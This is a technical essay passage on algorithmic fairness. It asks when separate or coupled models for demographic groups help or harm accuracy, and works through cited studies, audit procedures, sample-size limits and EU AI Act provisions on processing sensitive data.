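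Where the two models mostly agreed, splitting helped little. In two datasets, the models disagreed strongly but the groups had similar features. The theory guarantees a gain in this case, and splitting helped a lot in both datasets. When both the models and the features differed, the theory could not determine whether splitting would help. In these cases, splitting always helped logistic regression noticeably, but in some datasets it helped the more flexible decision trees only slightly. This agrees with the blood test example.

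The experiment does not address the problem that most worries developers, which is having too little data on a group, because every group had at least 8,000 records. The groups were also not real protected groups. The list that Dwork and colleagues published shows that in one of the two datasets with a guaranteed gain, a column named "Airline" stood in for the protected attribute.

A recent medical experiment used far fewer cases. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing chest X-ray model to detect an enlarged heart. They trained three versions, using images from patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or both. At each step, all three versions had the same number of images, with 5,000 showing no enlarged heart and between 100 and 500 showing one. They scored the models by average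 precision, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect.

With 100 positive images, the model trained on both ages scored 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the younger-only model and 0.64 for the older-only one. With 300, the mixed model scored 0.03 higher than the younger-only model, and with 500 neither age-specific model scored significantly higher than the mixed one. For photographs of the retina, the mixed model scored 0.05 higher than the older-only one at 300 positive images, and there was no significant difference at 100 or 400.

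Small groups may still gain from shared data, because the mixed model had no more images than the others, whereas a developer who pools real records usually has many more. The researchers also tested each model on patients of all ages, so they did not measure what would happen if each age group had its own model. Their confidence intervals do not include the variation from retraining the models. But the best-performing model changed as the number of cases grew, so a comparison at a single sample size can easily mislead.

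### The cost of coupling

Dwork and colleagues measure something else, the cost of coupling, which is the most that a coupled model's shared parameters can cost on any data whatsoever:

cost = max over all possible data of [loss of the best coupled model − loss of the best split models]

Unlike the benefit-of-splitting, it compares separate models with a coupled model instead of a blind one, averages the loss over everyone, and describes the worst case for a type of model, not the developer's own data.

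In the worst case, the cost of coupling for linear yes-or-no models is at least 1/4. This bound comes from a case where one input predicts the outcome perfectly but in opposite directions in the two groups. If that input is a yes-or-no fact and the four combinations of group and fact are equally common, a linear coupled model gets at least one of the four wrong, while separate models make no errors. Dwork and colleagues prove the same lower bound for linear regression under squared loss and for decision trees of limited size. A tree too small to check every relevant fact cannot always predict correctly, but a tree of unlimited size has no cost of coupling because it can branch on the group first. Wang and colleagues show that the corresponding worst case for blind models is at least 1/2.

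The figure of 1/4 is a warning about a type of model, and the difference on real data may be zero. It was roughly zero in the colorectal cancer study, where separate models were no fairer than a coupled one.

### Borrowing records from other groups

A developer who has too little data on one group can supplement it with data from other groups. Dwork and colleagues propose a simple way to do this, which is a form of transfer learning. To train a model for one group, they count each of its own records fully and give every other record a weight θ between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 produces a separate model trained only on the group's own records, and a weight of 1 counts all records equally.

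The best weight depends on how similar the groups are. Let Δ be a limit on how much the difference in error between any two models can vary from one group to another. If the group has n members, there are m other people and the developer is choosing among C candidate models, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen model's error exceeds the group's lowest possible error by at most

f(θ) = [√(2(n + θ²m) × ln(2C/δ)) + θmΔ] / (n + θm)

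The square root reflects chance, which borrowed records reduce. The term with Δ reflects the harm that unsuitable records do. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, there are 9,000 other people and 1,000 candidate models, Δ is 0.1 and δ is 5%:

| Weight on other people's records | Largest excess error |
|---|---|
| 0 (own records only) | 14.6 points |
| 0.2 | 12.5 points |
| 1 (everyone counts equally) | 13.6 points |

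A weight of about a fifth is best here. Once the group has more than about 2,100 members, the best weight by this formula is zero, which means ignoring the other records. If the groups are more alike and Δ is 0.05, the threshold is about 8,500 members. In practice nobody knows Δ, so Dwork and colleagues chose the weight by cross-validation. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of the records, trained on the rest with each of 11 weights, and kept the weight that worked best on the records set aside.

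They tried this with linear regression on 47 datasets (45 by another count in the paper), each with at least 100 records per group. Training separate models with transfer learning reduced the loss on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. Without transfer learning, the coupled models significantly outperformed the separate ones on a number of datasets. They plotted each dataset as a point and gave no average gain, so it is unclear how much improvement a developer should expect. Ustun and colleagues point out that some groups in these experiments still did worse with transfer learning.

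Dwork and colleagues ran a second, smaller test on photographs, training models to recognize people in suits. The photographs showed 462 men and 44 women in suits, and 1,295 people wearing something else. The coupled and separate models were both 94.5% accurate. They differed slightly in which women they ranked as most likely to be wearing a suit, and the coupled model's top ten included a woman in a tuxedo, which is more typical of men. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal. Missing all 44 women would lower a model's accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points, which shows how little overall accuracy depends on a small group.

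Training one model on all groups together can also make predictions less accurate for every group. *Enhanced Malignancy Prediction of Small Lung Nodules in Different Populations* compared models that predict from CT scans whether a lung nodule is cancerous. The accuracy of a model trained on two patient populations together was 27.6% lower for one population and 10.2% lower for the other than the accuracy of a model trained on that population alone. The populations came from different datasets, so differences in scanners and patient selection may explain part of the gap, and neither population is a protected group in the legal sense.

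### What to estimate first

The easiest useful measure is how often the groups' own models disagree. The developer trains a simple model for each group, runs both on the same people and compares their predictions. Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from the complexity term, the benefit of splitting cannot exceed the average disagreement in either group. This is because the developer could give everyone the women's model, and men's error rate would then rise by at most the share of men on whom the models disagree. If the models disagree about 3% of men, splitting can reduce the worst-off group's error by at most 3 percentage points, which for many developers will not be worth the legal risk.

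If the models disagree more often, the developer next estimates how much the two groups' features overlap. The developer trains another model to predict each person's group from the other inputs, and flags a record as male if the estimated chance exceeds the share of men in the data. If this flags 70% of men and 40% of women, the total variation distance between the groups is about 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A model that predicts group poorly will make the groups look more alike than they are.

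These numbers also give a minimum benefit, again before the complexity term:

½ × disagreement − TV − 1.5 × (sum of the two models' error rates)

The disagreement here is the higher of the two groups' disagreement rates. If the models disagree on 40% of people, TV is 0.05 and each model is wrong on 2% of its own group, the benefit is at least 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.09. If each model is wrong on 10%, the result is negative and the formula doesn't guarantee any benefit. That helps explain why only two of the 40 datasets had a guaranteed benefit.

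After that, the developer has to measure the gain on people whose records were not used in training. Gains on the training records don't show that separate models will predict better for new people. As Ustun and colleagues note, separate models that minimize errors on the training records always do at least as well on those records as the pooled model, even when they do worse on new people.

Small groups can make even a proper test inconclusive. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) calculates the gain for each group and proves that, with small groups or many attributes, no test can reliably tell whether every group gains. With five yes-or-no attributes there are 32 groups, so 10,000 patients leave about 310 in each. Suppose a group's separate model and the blind model give different answers for 10% of its members, and the separate model is truly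 better by 2 points. With 310 people, the standard error of the measured gain is about 1.8 points, so the developer can't distinguish the gain from zero. Doing so would take about 1,000 people in the group.

With unlimited data, the benefit of separate models cannot be negative, so a clearly negative estimate suggests that a group has too few records or that the training went wrong. It is not evidence that the groups are alike. A benefit that disappears when the blind model becomes more flexible suggests that the original blind model was too simple.

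Even large samples do not prevent this mistake. Wang and colleagues generated artificial data with 10,000 records per group and a known true benefit from splitting. They then estimated that benefit by training blind and separate models and subtracting their false error rates. They tried three standard types of model, and the estimates were far from the true benefit. In these data, a straight line separates ill from healthy people within each group, but the best blind model is not a straight line, so a linear blind model tends to make splitting look better than it is.

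Their own method came closer. It calculates the benefit from three models, one that predicts a person's group and two that predict risk, one for each group, without training a blind model. The method depends on all three being well calibrated, which is hard to check in a small group.

A developer can also repeat the comparison with half of the records. If the gain changes a lot, the smaller group's model still depends heavily on the amount of data, and the full-data result may also change as more records arrive.

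## Testing whether separate models harm any group

A model that uses sex and age can make fewer mistakes overall than a group-blind model but more mistakes about older women. The benefit-of-splitting can miss this because it depends only on the error of the worst-off group. A developer who wants to avoid harm therefore has to check every group. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2023) calls the standard for this check "fair use". The check requires training only one extra model, the group-blind one.

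### Rationality and envy-freeness

Let Rₛ(h) be the error rate of model h for group s, counting everyone the model might be used on and not only the people on record. Let h₀ be the group-blind model and hₛ the group's own model. The two conditions that Ustun and colleagues set are then:

- Rationality: Rₛ(hₛ) ≤ Rₛ(h₀) for every group s
- Envy-freeness: Rₛ(hₛ) ≤ Rₛ(hₜ) for every pair of groups s and t

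Suppose a hospital has three groups and finds these error rates (the numbers are invented):

| Patients | Blind model | Younger women's model | Older women's model | Men's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 22% | 17% | 25% | 28% |
| Older women | 24% | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| Men | 18% | 27% | 21% | 20% |

Younger women do best with their own model, so it meets both conditions. The men's model fails rationality, because men would do better with the blind model. The older women's model meets rationality but fails envy-freeness, because the men's model is more accurate for them. That could happen if the hospital has few records of older women and their risks resemble men's.

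If both conditions hold, people who want an accurate prediction do best on average by stating their group truthfully. In the table, an older woman would do better by claiming to be a man, and a man would do better by leaving the question blank. Suriyakumar and colleagues see the two conditions as a minimum and warn against treating them as a "rubber stamp" for consent.

### The audit step by step

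1. Before training anything, set aside some of the records for the audit.
2. List the smallest groups that the recorded attributes define, such as women over 60, and not only women and people over 60.
3. On the remaining records, train the model under audit and a group-blind model of the same type.
4. Run every model on the held-out records and fill in a table like the one above. For a coupled model, change each person's recorded group and run the model again.
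5. Wherever a group does worse with its own model than with another, test whether chance could explain the difference.
6. Tighten the threshold to allow for the number of tests.

The table can report whichever measure suits the decision. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest the error rate for a yes-or-no diagnosis, calibration for a risk score and ranking performance for triage. Using these measures assumes that people benefit from accurate predictions, which is often false in lending and sentencing.

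McNemar's test is the usual choice for comparing error rates in step 5. It counts only the people for whom one model is right and the other wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, each model is equally likely to be the correct one for any of these people.

### Three women and one man

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,152 patients and a model that screens for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They trained a blind logistic regression and a coupled one that also used sex and three age bands:

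| Patients | Number | Error, blind | Error, with sex and age | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | about −5 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | about +1 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | about −4 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | about −1 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | about +3 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | about −5 |
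| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | about −11 |

A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that using sex and age helps, but women over 60 and men under 30 do worse.

A coupled model can cause such losses because it adds one amount for sex and another for age, and uses the same amounts for every combination of the two. In a simplified example from the same paper, 24 young women and 27 older men are healthy, and 25 young men and 25 older women are ill. With no other information, the blind model classifies everyone as healthy and makes 50 errors. No two amounts can fit all four groups, so the best coupled model misclassifies the smallest group, the young women, as ill. It makes 24 errors, all of them about young women, for whom the blind model made none.

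But the losses in the apnea table are small. The evidence of harm to the older women would be strongest if the models disagreed about exactly three of them and the blind model was right each time. If each model were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, this would happen 12.5% of the time. For the young men, the corresponding figure is 50%. Neither result would be significant at the 10% level that the researchers use.

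These errors were also measured on the training records, so they are a poor guide to errors on new patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the same effects appear on held-out data. In their larger experiment, which held out a fifth of the records, the error rate of a coupled model of this kind was 1.0 point higher overall than the blind model's, and 9.6 points higher for the group harmed most. But a fifth of the records includes only about 25 women over 60 and 10 men under 30.

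The number of tests makes small groups even harder to check. Six groups need six tests of rationality and 30 of envy-freeness. If every model were equally accurate for every group and each test had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the audit would produce three or four false alarms on average. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, from 10% to 0.28%. To meet that threshold, the other model must be right about at least nine people whom the group's own model gets wrong, with no cases of the reverse. The audit could therefore detect harm to the 10 young men only if their own model was wrong about at least nine of them.

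### Who has to prove what

An audit that finds no significant harm may have too little data to detect it, so the starting assumption matters. Ustun and colleagues assume that separate models are harmless and reject them only if the held-out data show otherwise. They call this assumption optimistic, and defend it by noting that their separate models always meet both conditions on the training records. This offers little reassurance for a small group, because its model may have overfitted those records.

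The reverse test assumes that a separate model harms the group and accepts it only if the data rule that out. Suppose a hospital audits 200 older women, and their separate model and the blind model disagree about 20 of them. If the blind model is right about 12 and the separate model about 8, the separate model makes four more errors. Chance alone would produce a result at least this bad 25% of the time, so the optimistic test accepts the separate model. If the separate model is instead right about 12, it makes four fewer errors, but the reverse test still rejects it because chance alone would produce a result at least this good 25% of the time.

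A developer should therefore report the size of the difference and its uncertainty as well as the test's conclusion. In the first case, the women's own model raises their error by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +6. The hospital can then see that a serious loss of accuracy and a small gain are both possible.

The reverse test is better for an attribute that the law treats with suspicion. A public hospital that uses race has to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires the hospital to justify that use, and a lack of evidence of harm is a weak justification. The reverse test also makes sense for attributes that are sensitive or expensive to collect, such as HIV status. The optimistic test is easier to defend when a heart model uses sex, if the hospital has enough records for the test to detect a real loss.

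Anyone copying a test from the literature should check its direction. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the optimistic test in words, but the formula beside that description, in both the 2022 and 2023 versions of the paper, takes "no gain" as its starting assumption. A developer who followed the formula could find a significant gain and record it as a violation.

### Six clinical datasets

In their main experiment, Suriyakumar and colleagues used six clinical datasets. They tried three types of model and three ways of using the attributes: a coupled model, a coupled model with an extra term for each combination of attributes, and separate models. The separate logistic regressions changed the error rate on held-out patients as follows, in percentage points, with a plus sign where separate models made fewer errors than the blind one:

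| Prediction | Patients | Groups | Everyone | Group that gained most | Group that lost most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6, by age and sex | +7.0 | +21.7 | −7.8 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, first database | 1,341 | 4, by age and sex | −0.9 | +13.0 | −8.6 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, second database | 5,289 | 4, by age and sex | +2.2 | +7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | 4, by age and sex | +2.6 | +10.6 | −8.4 |
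| Death in hospital after intensive care | over 21,000 | 6, by age and sex | +3.2 | +20.8 | −0.6 |
| Death in intensive care | 7,797 | 4, by age and HIV status | +0.4 | +3.5 | −23.3 |

Separate models reduced the overall error in five of the six datasets, but in three of those five, some group did at least 7.8 points worse. The heart disease figures are close to meaningless because the held-out data include only about nine patients per group, so one patient changes a group's result by 11 points. The 23.3-point loss in the last row occurred despite a dataset of almost 8,000 people, probably because few of them had HIV.

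For the ordinary coupled model, the researchers report a statistically significant loss for at least one group in four of the six datasets. The counts behind this claim look unreliable, because the table for sleep apnea lists six significant gains and four significant losses among six groups, and no group can have both. The sizes of the gains and losses are better evidence.

None of the three approaches avoided harm everywhere. In the first cardiogenic shock database, the coupled model harmed older men. Adding a term for each combination of age and sex removed that harm, but the new model harmed older women.

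### Race and sex in a kidney-injury model

The same researchers audited a model that predicts whether critically ill patients with acute kidney injury will die in intensive care. This differs from the equations that estimate kidney function, though it raises the same question about race. The 2,066 patients were all receiving continuous dialysis, and 51.1% died. A coupled logistic regression with sex and race gave these results on held-out patients:

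| Patients | Error of the coupled model | Gain over the blind model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | +3.5 |
| White women | 21.9% | +2.0 |
| Women of other races | 20.4% | +6.6 |
| Black men | 29.4% | −2.7 |
| White men | 21.9% | +8.1 |
| Men of other races | 25.3% | −1.9 |

Adding race and sex to the model made its predictions worse for Black men and for men of other races. Men of other races would have had 5.6 points less error if the hospital had recorded their race as anything else, so the model also fails envy-freeness. For Black women, the model with race and sex was more accurate than the blind model but still less accurate than a coin toss. A separate model for them cut the error by about another 33 points.

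The paper's text gives a different range of gains for the same model than its table does, from −5.2 to +6.8 points, and the held-out set has only about 410 patients across six groups, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the text and the table agree on which two groups lost, and the case against assuming that race helps every group doesn't depend on the exact figures. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that a clinical model should include race only if there is evidence that it helps.

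### Splitting only where it helps

The groups a developer most wants to protect are often too small for a model of their own. Ustun and colleagues deal with this through recursive decoupling, which gives some groups their own models and lets others share. It works like growing and pruning a decision tree:

1. Start with one blind model for everyone.
2. Try splitting the people by each attribute, such as sex or age band, and train a model for each resulting group. Skip any split that would leave a group with too few records.
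3. Score each split by how likely it is to violate rationality or envy-freeness, and keep the one with the lowest score.
4. Repeat within each branch until no splits remain, saving the tree at every stage.
5. Test every saved tree on held-out records and discard any that significantly harms a group.
6. From the remaining trees, choose the one with the lowest error for the worst-off group.

The score is the sum of 4 × exp(−n × gap²/2) over all comparisons, where n is the size of the group and the gap is the group's advantage on the training records. A group of 1,000 people with a gap of 10 percentage points adds about 0.03. With a gap of 5 points, it adds more than 1, which gives no assurance because the score is an upper limit on a probability.

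Younger and older women may share a women's model, but it must be good enough for each group. Otherwise a developer could report a gain for women overall that hides a loss for older women. The researchers compare this to gerrymandering.

They compared this method with separate logistic regressions for every group on five datasets. Two of the datasets contain the records of defendants whom courts had scored with COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. The researchers did not test COMPAS itself, but trained new models to predict arrest and violent crime. The table counts significant violations of either condition on held-out data and gives the gain of the group that gained most, in points:

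| Prediction | Groups | Violations, all separate | Largest gain, all separate | Violations, recursive | Largest gain, recursive | Models in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census records | 12 | 1 | 17.6 | 0 | 10.0 | 9 |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 0 | 13.7 | 0 | 30.8 | 2 |
| Arrest (COMPAS data) | 6 | 3 | 11.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Violent crime (COMPAS data) | 6 | 0 | 13.6 | 0 | 14.4 | 6 |

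For arrests, six separate models gave one group a gain of 11.5 points but produced three violations. The tree used two models and caused no detected harm, but the largest gain fell to 2.2 points. For violent crime, the tree gave every group its own model. Part of the improvement comes from the training method. The recursive version minimized errors directly. When the same tree was paired with ordinary logistic regression, violations reappeared on four of the five datasets.

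The zeros mean only that an optimistic test at the 10% level found no harm. The arrest data leave about 300 held-out people per group, so the test could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

### How many people an audit needs

Ustun and colleagues also prove how many training records are enough to guarantee both conditions without a held-out test. Let ε be the smallest advantage, on the training records, that a group's own model has over any alternative. With |H| candidate models and |Z| groups, both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ if every group has at least this many people:

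n = [64 × ln|H| + 4 × ln(2|Z|²/δ)] / ε²

With a million candidate models, four groups, a 5% chance of failure and an advantage of 5 points, the first term is 884 and the second is 26. Dividing their sum by 0.0025 gives about 364,000 people per group. With an advantage of 10 points, the figure falls to about 91,000. None of the five datasets has nearly that many people per group.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller group may be large enough. The number is so large mainly because the same records are used both to choose the models and to test them, so the guarantee has to cover every model that training might have picked. Held-out records avoid this problem because the models are already fixed. If two fixed models disagree on a quarter of a group, about 600 held-out people give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points at the 5% significance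 level. Correcting for 16 tests raises the number to about 1,300.

Cornelis and colleagues approach the question from the other side and calculate a minimum below which no test can be reliable. To keep the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at 25% or less, with d groups of equal size and a required gain of ε, each group needs at least

n = ln(1 + d) / ln(1 + ε²)

people. For four groups and a gain of 5 points, that is about 645. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the two models disagree about everyone. If they disagree about a tenth of the group, the minimum falls to roughly a tenth as many.

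### Too many groups to check

Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves their average size. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, calculated where this makes an audit impossible. They used the strict test, which presumes that the model harms at least one group and accepts it only on evidence that every group gains at least ε. With d groups of m people each, they prove that the error of even the best test is, in the worst case, at least

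1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

The paper defines this error as the average of the two error rates. But guessing achieves an average of 50%, so a lower limit above 50% makes sense only for their sum.

Suppose a developer has a record for each of 8 billion people and wants to confirm a gain of 1 point for every group. The limit is 13% with 18 yes-or-no attributes but 97% with 19, which create 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people each. At 97%, the best possible test is barely better than guessing. With 50,000 records, which is large for a medical dataset, Monteiro Paes and colleagues allow at most three yes-or-no attributes. Under the stricter, later formula from Cornelis and colleagues, two attributes would require about 64,000 records, so 50,000 would support only one.

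These are worst cases, and real models that mostly agree are easier to compare. But a hospital that records 20 attributes can't guarantee that its model harms none of the groups defined by combinations of them. It has to choose a few groups to test in advance, preferably those with a known medical reason for concern.

The choice of what to predict also matters. Cornelis and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records to predict how long patients would stay, with and without age and race, and audited them on 13,337 patients. When the model predicted only whether a stay would exceed three days, adding age and race reduced the overall error by 0.26 points but raised it by 2.2 points, or about 15 patients, among the 696 nonwhite patients under 45. The researchers had decided that a gain of 0.2 points would be worthwhile, but any test using that threshold would be wrong at least 40% of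 the time. When the model instead predicted the length of the stay, adding age and race improved predictions for all four groups, and the researchers found no such barrier to testing. The length of a stay gives more information about each patient than whether it exceeded three days.

### Choosing between a shared model and a group expert

Recent methods try to get the advantages of separate models without exposing small groups to bad ones. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method for medical images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a final layer makes the diagnosis from that list. The method trains the network to keep the groups apart in those numbers and gives each group its own final layer, producing an "expert" for each group. It then compares each expert with an ordinary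 model trained on everyone, using a separate set of validation images, and uses the expert only for groups that do better with it.

They also tested the simpler approach of adding separate final layers to the ordinary network. The table gives overall scores on the ranking measure, multiplied by 100, so that random guessing gets 50:

| Images and attribute | One model for everyone | Separate final layers | Selective experts |
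|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by sex | 84.1 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Skin lesions, by age | 84.1 | 83.9 | 84.6 |
| Glaucoma, by sex | 81.6 | 84.4 | 82.3 |
| Glaucoma, by race | 82.6 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

Separate layers did worse than one shared model on the skin dataset, where group sizes vary widely, but did best on the glaucoma dataset, where the groups are nearly equal. Selective experts never did worse than the shared model on these datasets or on the chest X-rays and photographs of faces, but most of the gains were under 1 point. Selective experts look like a sensible default for unequal groups, while a developer with plenty of data on every group may do better with plain separate models.

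The method has two weaknesses. The first is that it relies on the validation images resembling those of later patients. In one glaucoma run, the shared model did better for one group on the validation images, but that group's expert did better on the test images. The same mistake could as easily give a group an expert that is worse than the shared model. The second weakness appears in a version of the method that also tries to narrow the gap between groups. In another run, this version gave one sex the shared model, which scored 82.0, although that group's expert scored 83.1. Tan and colleagues count this as harmless because neither group did worse than with the shared model, but one group missed an available improvement and the other gained nothing from it.

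### What to do after a failed test

The quickest remedy is to give the harmed group either the blind model or another group's model, whichever is more accurate for the harmed group. Everyone else's predictions stay the same. In the kidney-injury case, Black men and men of other races would get the blind model, which would remove the failures of rationality.

With race, this remedy is legally risky, because a hospital that runs the blind model for Black men and another model for white men still uses race to choose between them and would have to defend that choice. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that the hospital could instead stop using race for men, which they estimate would reduce the overall error by 1 point. On the figures in their table, white men would then lose the gain of about 8 points that they get from the use of race, and the hospital would have to decide whether that loss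 is a harm or the end of an advantage it could not justify.

The developer can also try to build a better model for the group by collecting more of its records, borrowing records from similar groups or merging it with one of them. Each remedy requires a new audit of every group, because it may shift the harm to another group, as it did from older men to older women with cardiogenic shock. The new audit needs records that were not used to choose the remedy. If a developer tries ten remedies on the same held-out patients and keeps the best, some of its apparent advantage will be due to luck. Ustun and colleagues therefore divide their data into three parts: half for training, a quarter for discarding bad trees and a quarter for the final check.

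Often the audit finds neither a gain nor a harm. In that case, Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend not asking patients for the attribute, especially if it is sensitive. Race is an exception, because a hospital can't check how well a model works for each racial group without recording patients' race. They advise telling patients that the hospital will use this information to evaluate the model, not to make predictions about them.

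A model that passes the audit can also fail it later if the patients change. In an example adapted from the same paper, 5 of 30 people in a group are ill. The group's own model calls them all healthy and makes 5 errors, while the blind model calls them all ill and makes 25. If the disease spreads until 30 of 55 are ill, the group's own model makes 30 errors and the blind model still makes 25. A hospital that keeps the blind model running in the background can repeat the audit every year and notice when the group's own model starts doing worse.

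## What can be done when the model may not use group membership

An American lender may not train a separate model for women, even if its single model predicts poorly for them, but it can reduce the errors in other ways. Its developers can improve the inputs, choose a more flexible model, use sex only to test the model or only to train it, or let the model infer sex from other inputs. Where the law allows, they can also keep one model and set a different cut-off for each group. The legal risk grows roughly in that order.

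### Better inputs and a more flexible model

The safest remedy is to measure directly whatever group membership stands in for. Kidney specialists did this when they added a test for cystatin C. A warehouse could likewise measure lifting strength, and a lender could use rent payments to help assess applicants with short work histories. However, everyone then has to take a second blood test or complete more paperwork, and sometimes nobody knows what to measure.

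Collecting more records of the badly served group can move error to the other group instead of removing it. For example, the invented symptom means an 80% risk for women and a 60% risk for men. Suppose a blind model predicts the average risk of the patients on record. If a tenth of them are women, it predicts 62%, which is 18 points too low for women and 2 points too high for men. If the hospital collects records until half are women, the model predicts 70%, which is 10 points too low for women and 10 points too high for men. More records remove error only where the model had too few records of women to pick up a pattern.

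A more flexible model can do better when the groups' inputs barely overlap, as in the blood test example. Such a model in effect infers the patient's sex, but American courts would probably not call that disparate treatment, because the developer trained it only to predict illness and had no purpose concerning sex. However, a more flexible model needs more data and is harder to explain. The difficulty of explaining it matters to lenders, who must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision.

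Deleting suspicious inputs is a weaker remedy. Amazon's résumé-review model did not use applicants' sex. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the model learned that the company had hired few engineers from women's colleges and marked down applications that mentioned one. Amazon could have deleted the names of colleges, but sports and career breaks can also indicate an applicant's sex. Finding this kind of problem also requires knowing which applicants are women.

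### Using the attribute only to test the model

A developer can keep group membership in a separate file and use it to compare the blind model's errors across groups. This doesn't improve the model by itself, but it shows where to look for better inputs. The test carries little legal risk if the developer does it before using the model. New Haven lost *Ricci* because it acted on the results after the exam. American lenders face a larger obstacle, because they mostly may not collect data on group membership outside mortgages.

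European law now lets more organizations process sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally gave this permission to providers (the companies that develop AI systems) for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring tools and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. Its preamble gives the example of risk scores for people applying for public permits.

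The text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets beside the old version, attaches several conditions:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The organization must limit reuse, control and document access, and apply up-to-date security.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
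- The organization must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It must record why it needed the data.

The ban on access by others seems to prevent a company from giving the raw records to an outside auditor. The EU's data protection authorities asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026, the National Law Review reported, and the negotiators restored the "strict necessity" standard, according to Mondaq. Most duties for high-risk systems in hiring and credit now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but according to the preamble, developers should be able to use the permission while they prepare.

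Article 4a removes an obstacle in data protection law but does not change equality law. The term "correction" seems to cover training on the attribute, but a model that needed each applicant's race when making a decision would not fit a rule that requires the data to be deleted. Developers don't need Article 4a to test by sex or age, which the ordinary data protection rules already allow.

### Using the attribute only in training

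Many researchers hoped to avoid the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact by showing the model the protected attribute in training and withholding it afterwards. One common method adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (average score of men − average score of women)²

A larger λ makes training put more weight on bringing the two averages together. The finished model takes only the permitted inputs, so it has no disparate treatment under Zafar and colleagues' definition.

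Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley examined such methods in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). In their invented hiring data, an employer had hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so the employer hired about half of the men and roughly one woman in seven. The records also included hair length, which had not affected hiring. The researchers then trained a blind model to hire men and women at similar rates.

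The only way for such a model to favor women is to favor something that women have more of. If women's hair is 10 centimeters longer on average, counting each centimeter as 0.6 years of experience cancels the six-year gap. Suppose the employer used to require 10 years, and the new rule requires 18 points, one for each year and 0.6 for each centimeter. The last column shows the alternative of judging experience alone with a separate cut-off for each sex, 7 years for women and 13 for men:

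| Applicant | Experience | Hair | Old rule | Blind rule trained for parity | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 14 years | 5 cm | Hired | Rejected (17 points) | Hired |
| Woman | 7 years | 25 cm | Rejected | Hired (22 points) | Hired |
| Man | 9 years | 20 cm | Rejected | Hired (21 points) | Rejected |
| Man | 14 years | 5 cm | Hired | Rejected (17 points) | Hired |

The blind rule rejects the better-qualified woman for having short hair and hires the less experienced man. In the researchers' simulation, the model likewise turned away several women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and hired long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

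Separate cut-offs never reorder people within a group, which is also why they lose less accuracy. Let p be an applicant's chance of doing well in the job. Hiring the applicant is the right decision with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p, so switching from rejection to hiring changes the expected number of right decisions by 2p − 1. Suppose an employer wants to hire one more woman and the candidates have chances of 45% and 30%. Hiring the first lowers the expected number of right decisions by 0.1, and hiring the second lowers it by 0.4. A separate cut-off always picks the first, but a rule that relies on hair may pick the second. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any permitted gap in hiring rates, the most accurate rule is a separate cut-off for each group.

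They found the same reordering in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program at a large American university over 11 years. The university had admitted men and women at rates within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained on half of the records and tested on the rest. The permitted inputs, such as country and field of interest, revealed little about gender, and a model trained to predict gender from them scored only 0.59 on the ranking measure. Training for parity nevertheless changed some decisions. Many of the applicants who gained were men whose records resembled those of women, while women whose records resembled those of men lost out.

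The experiment used artificial bias and simple linear models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either. Any blind model that has to favor women can do so only by favoring people whose inputs suggest they are women. When the inputs predict sex poorly, many of the people it favors are men.

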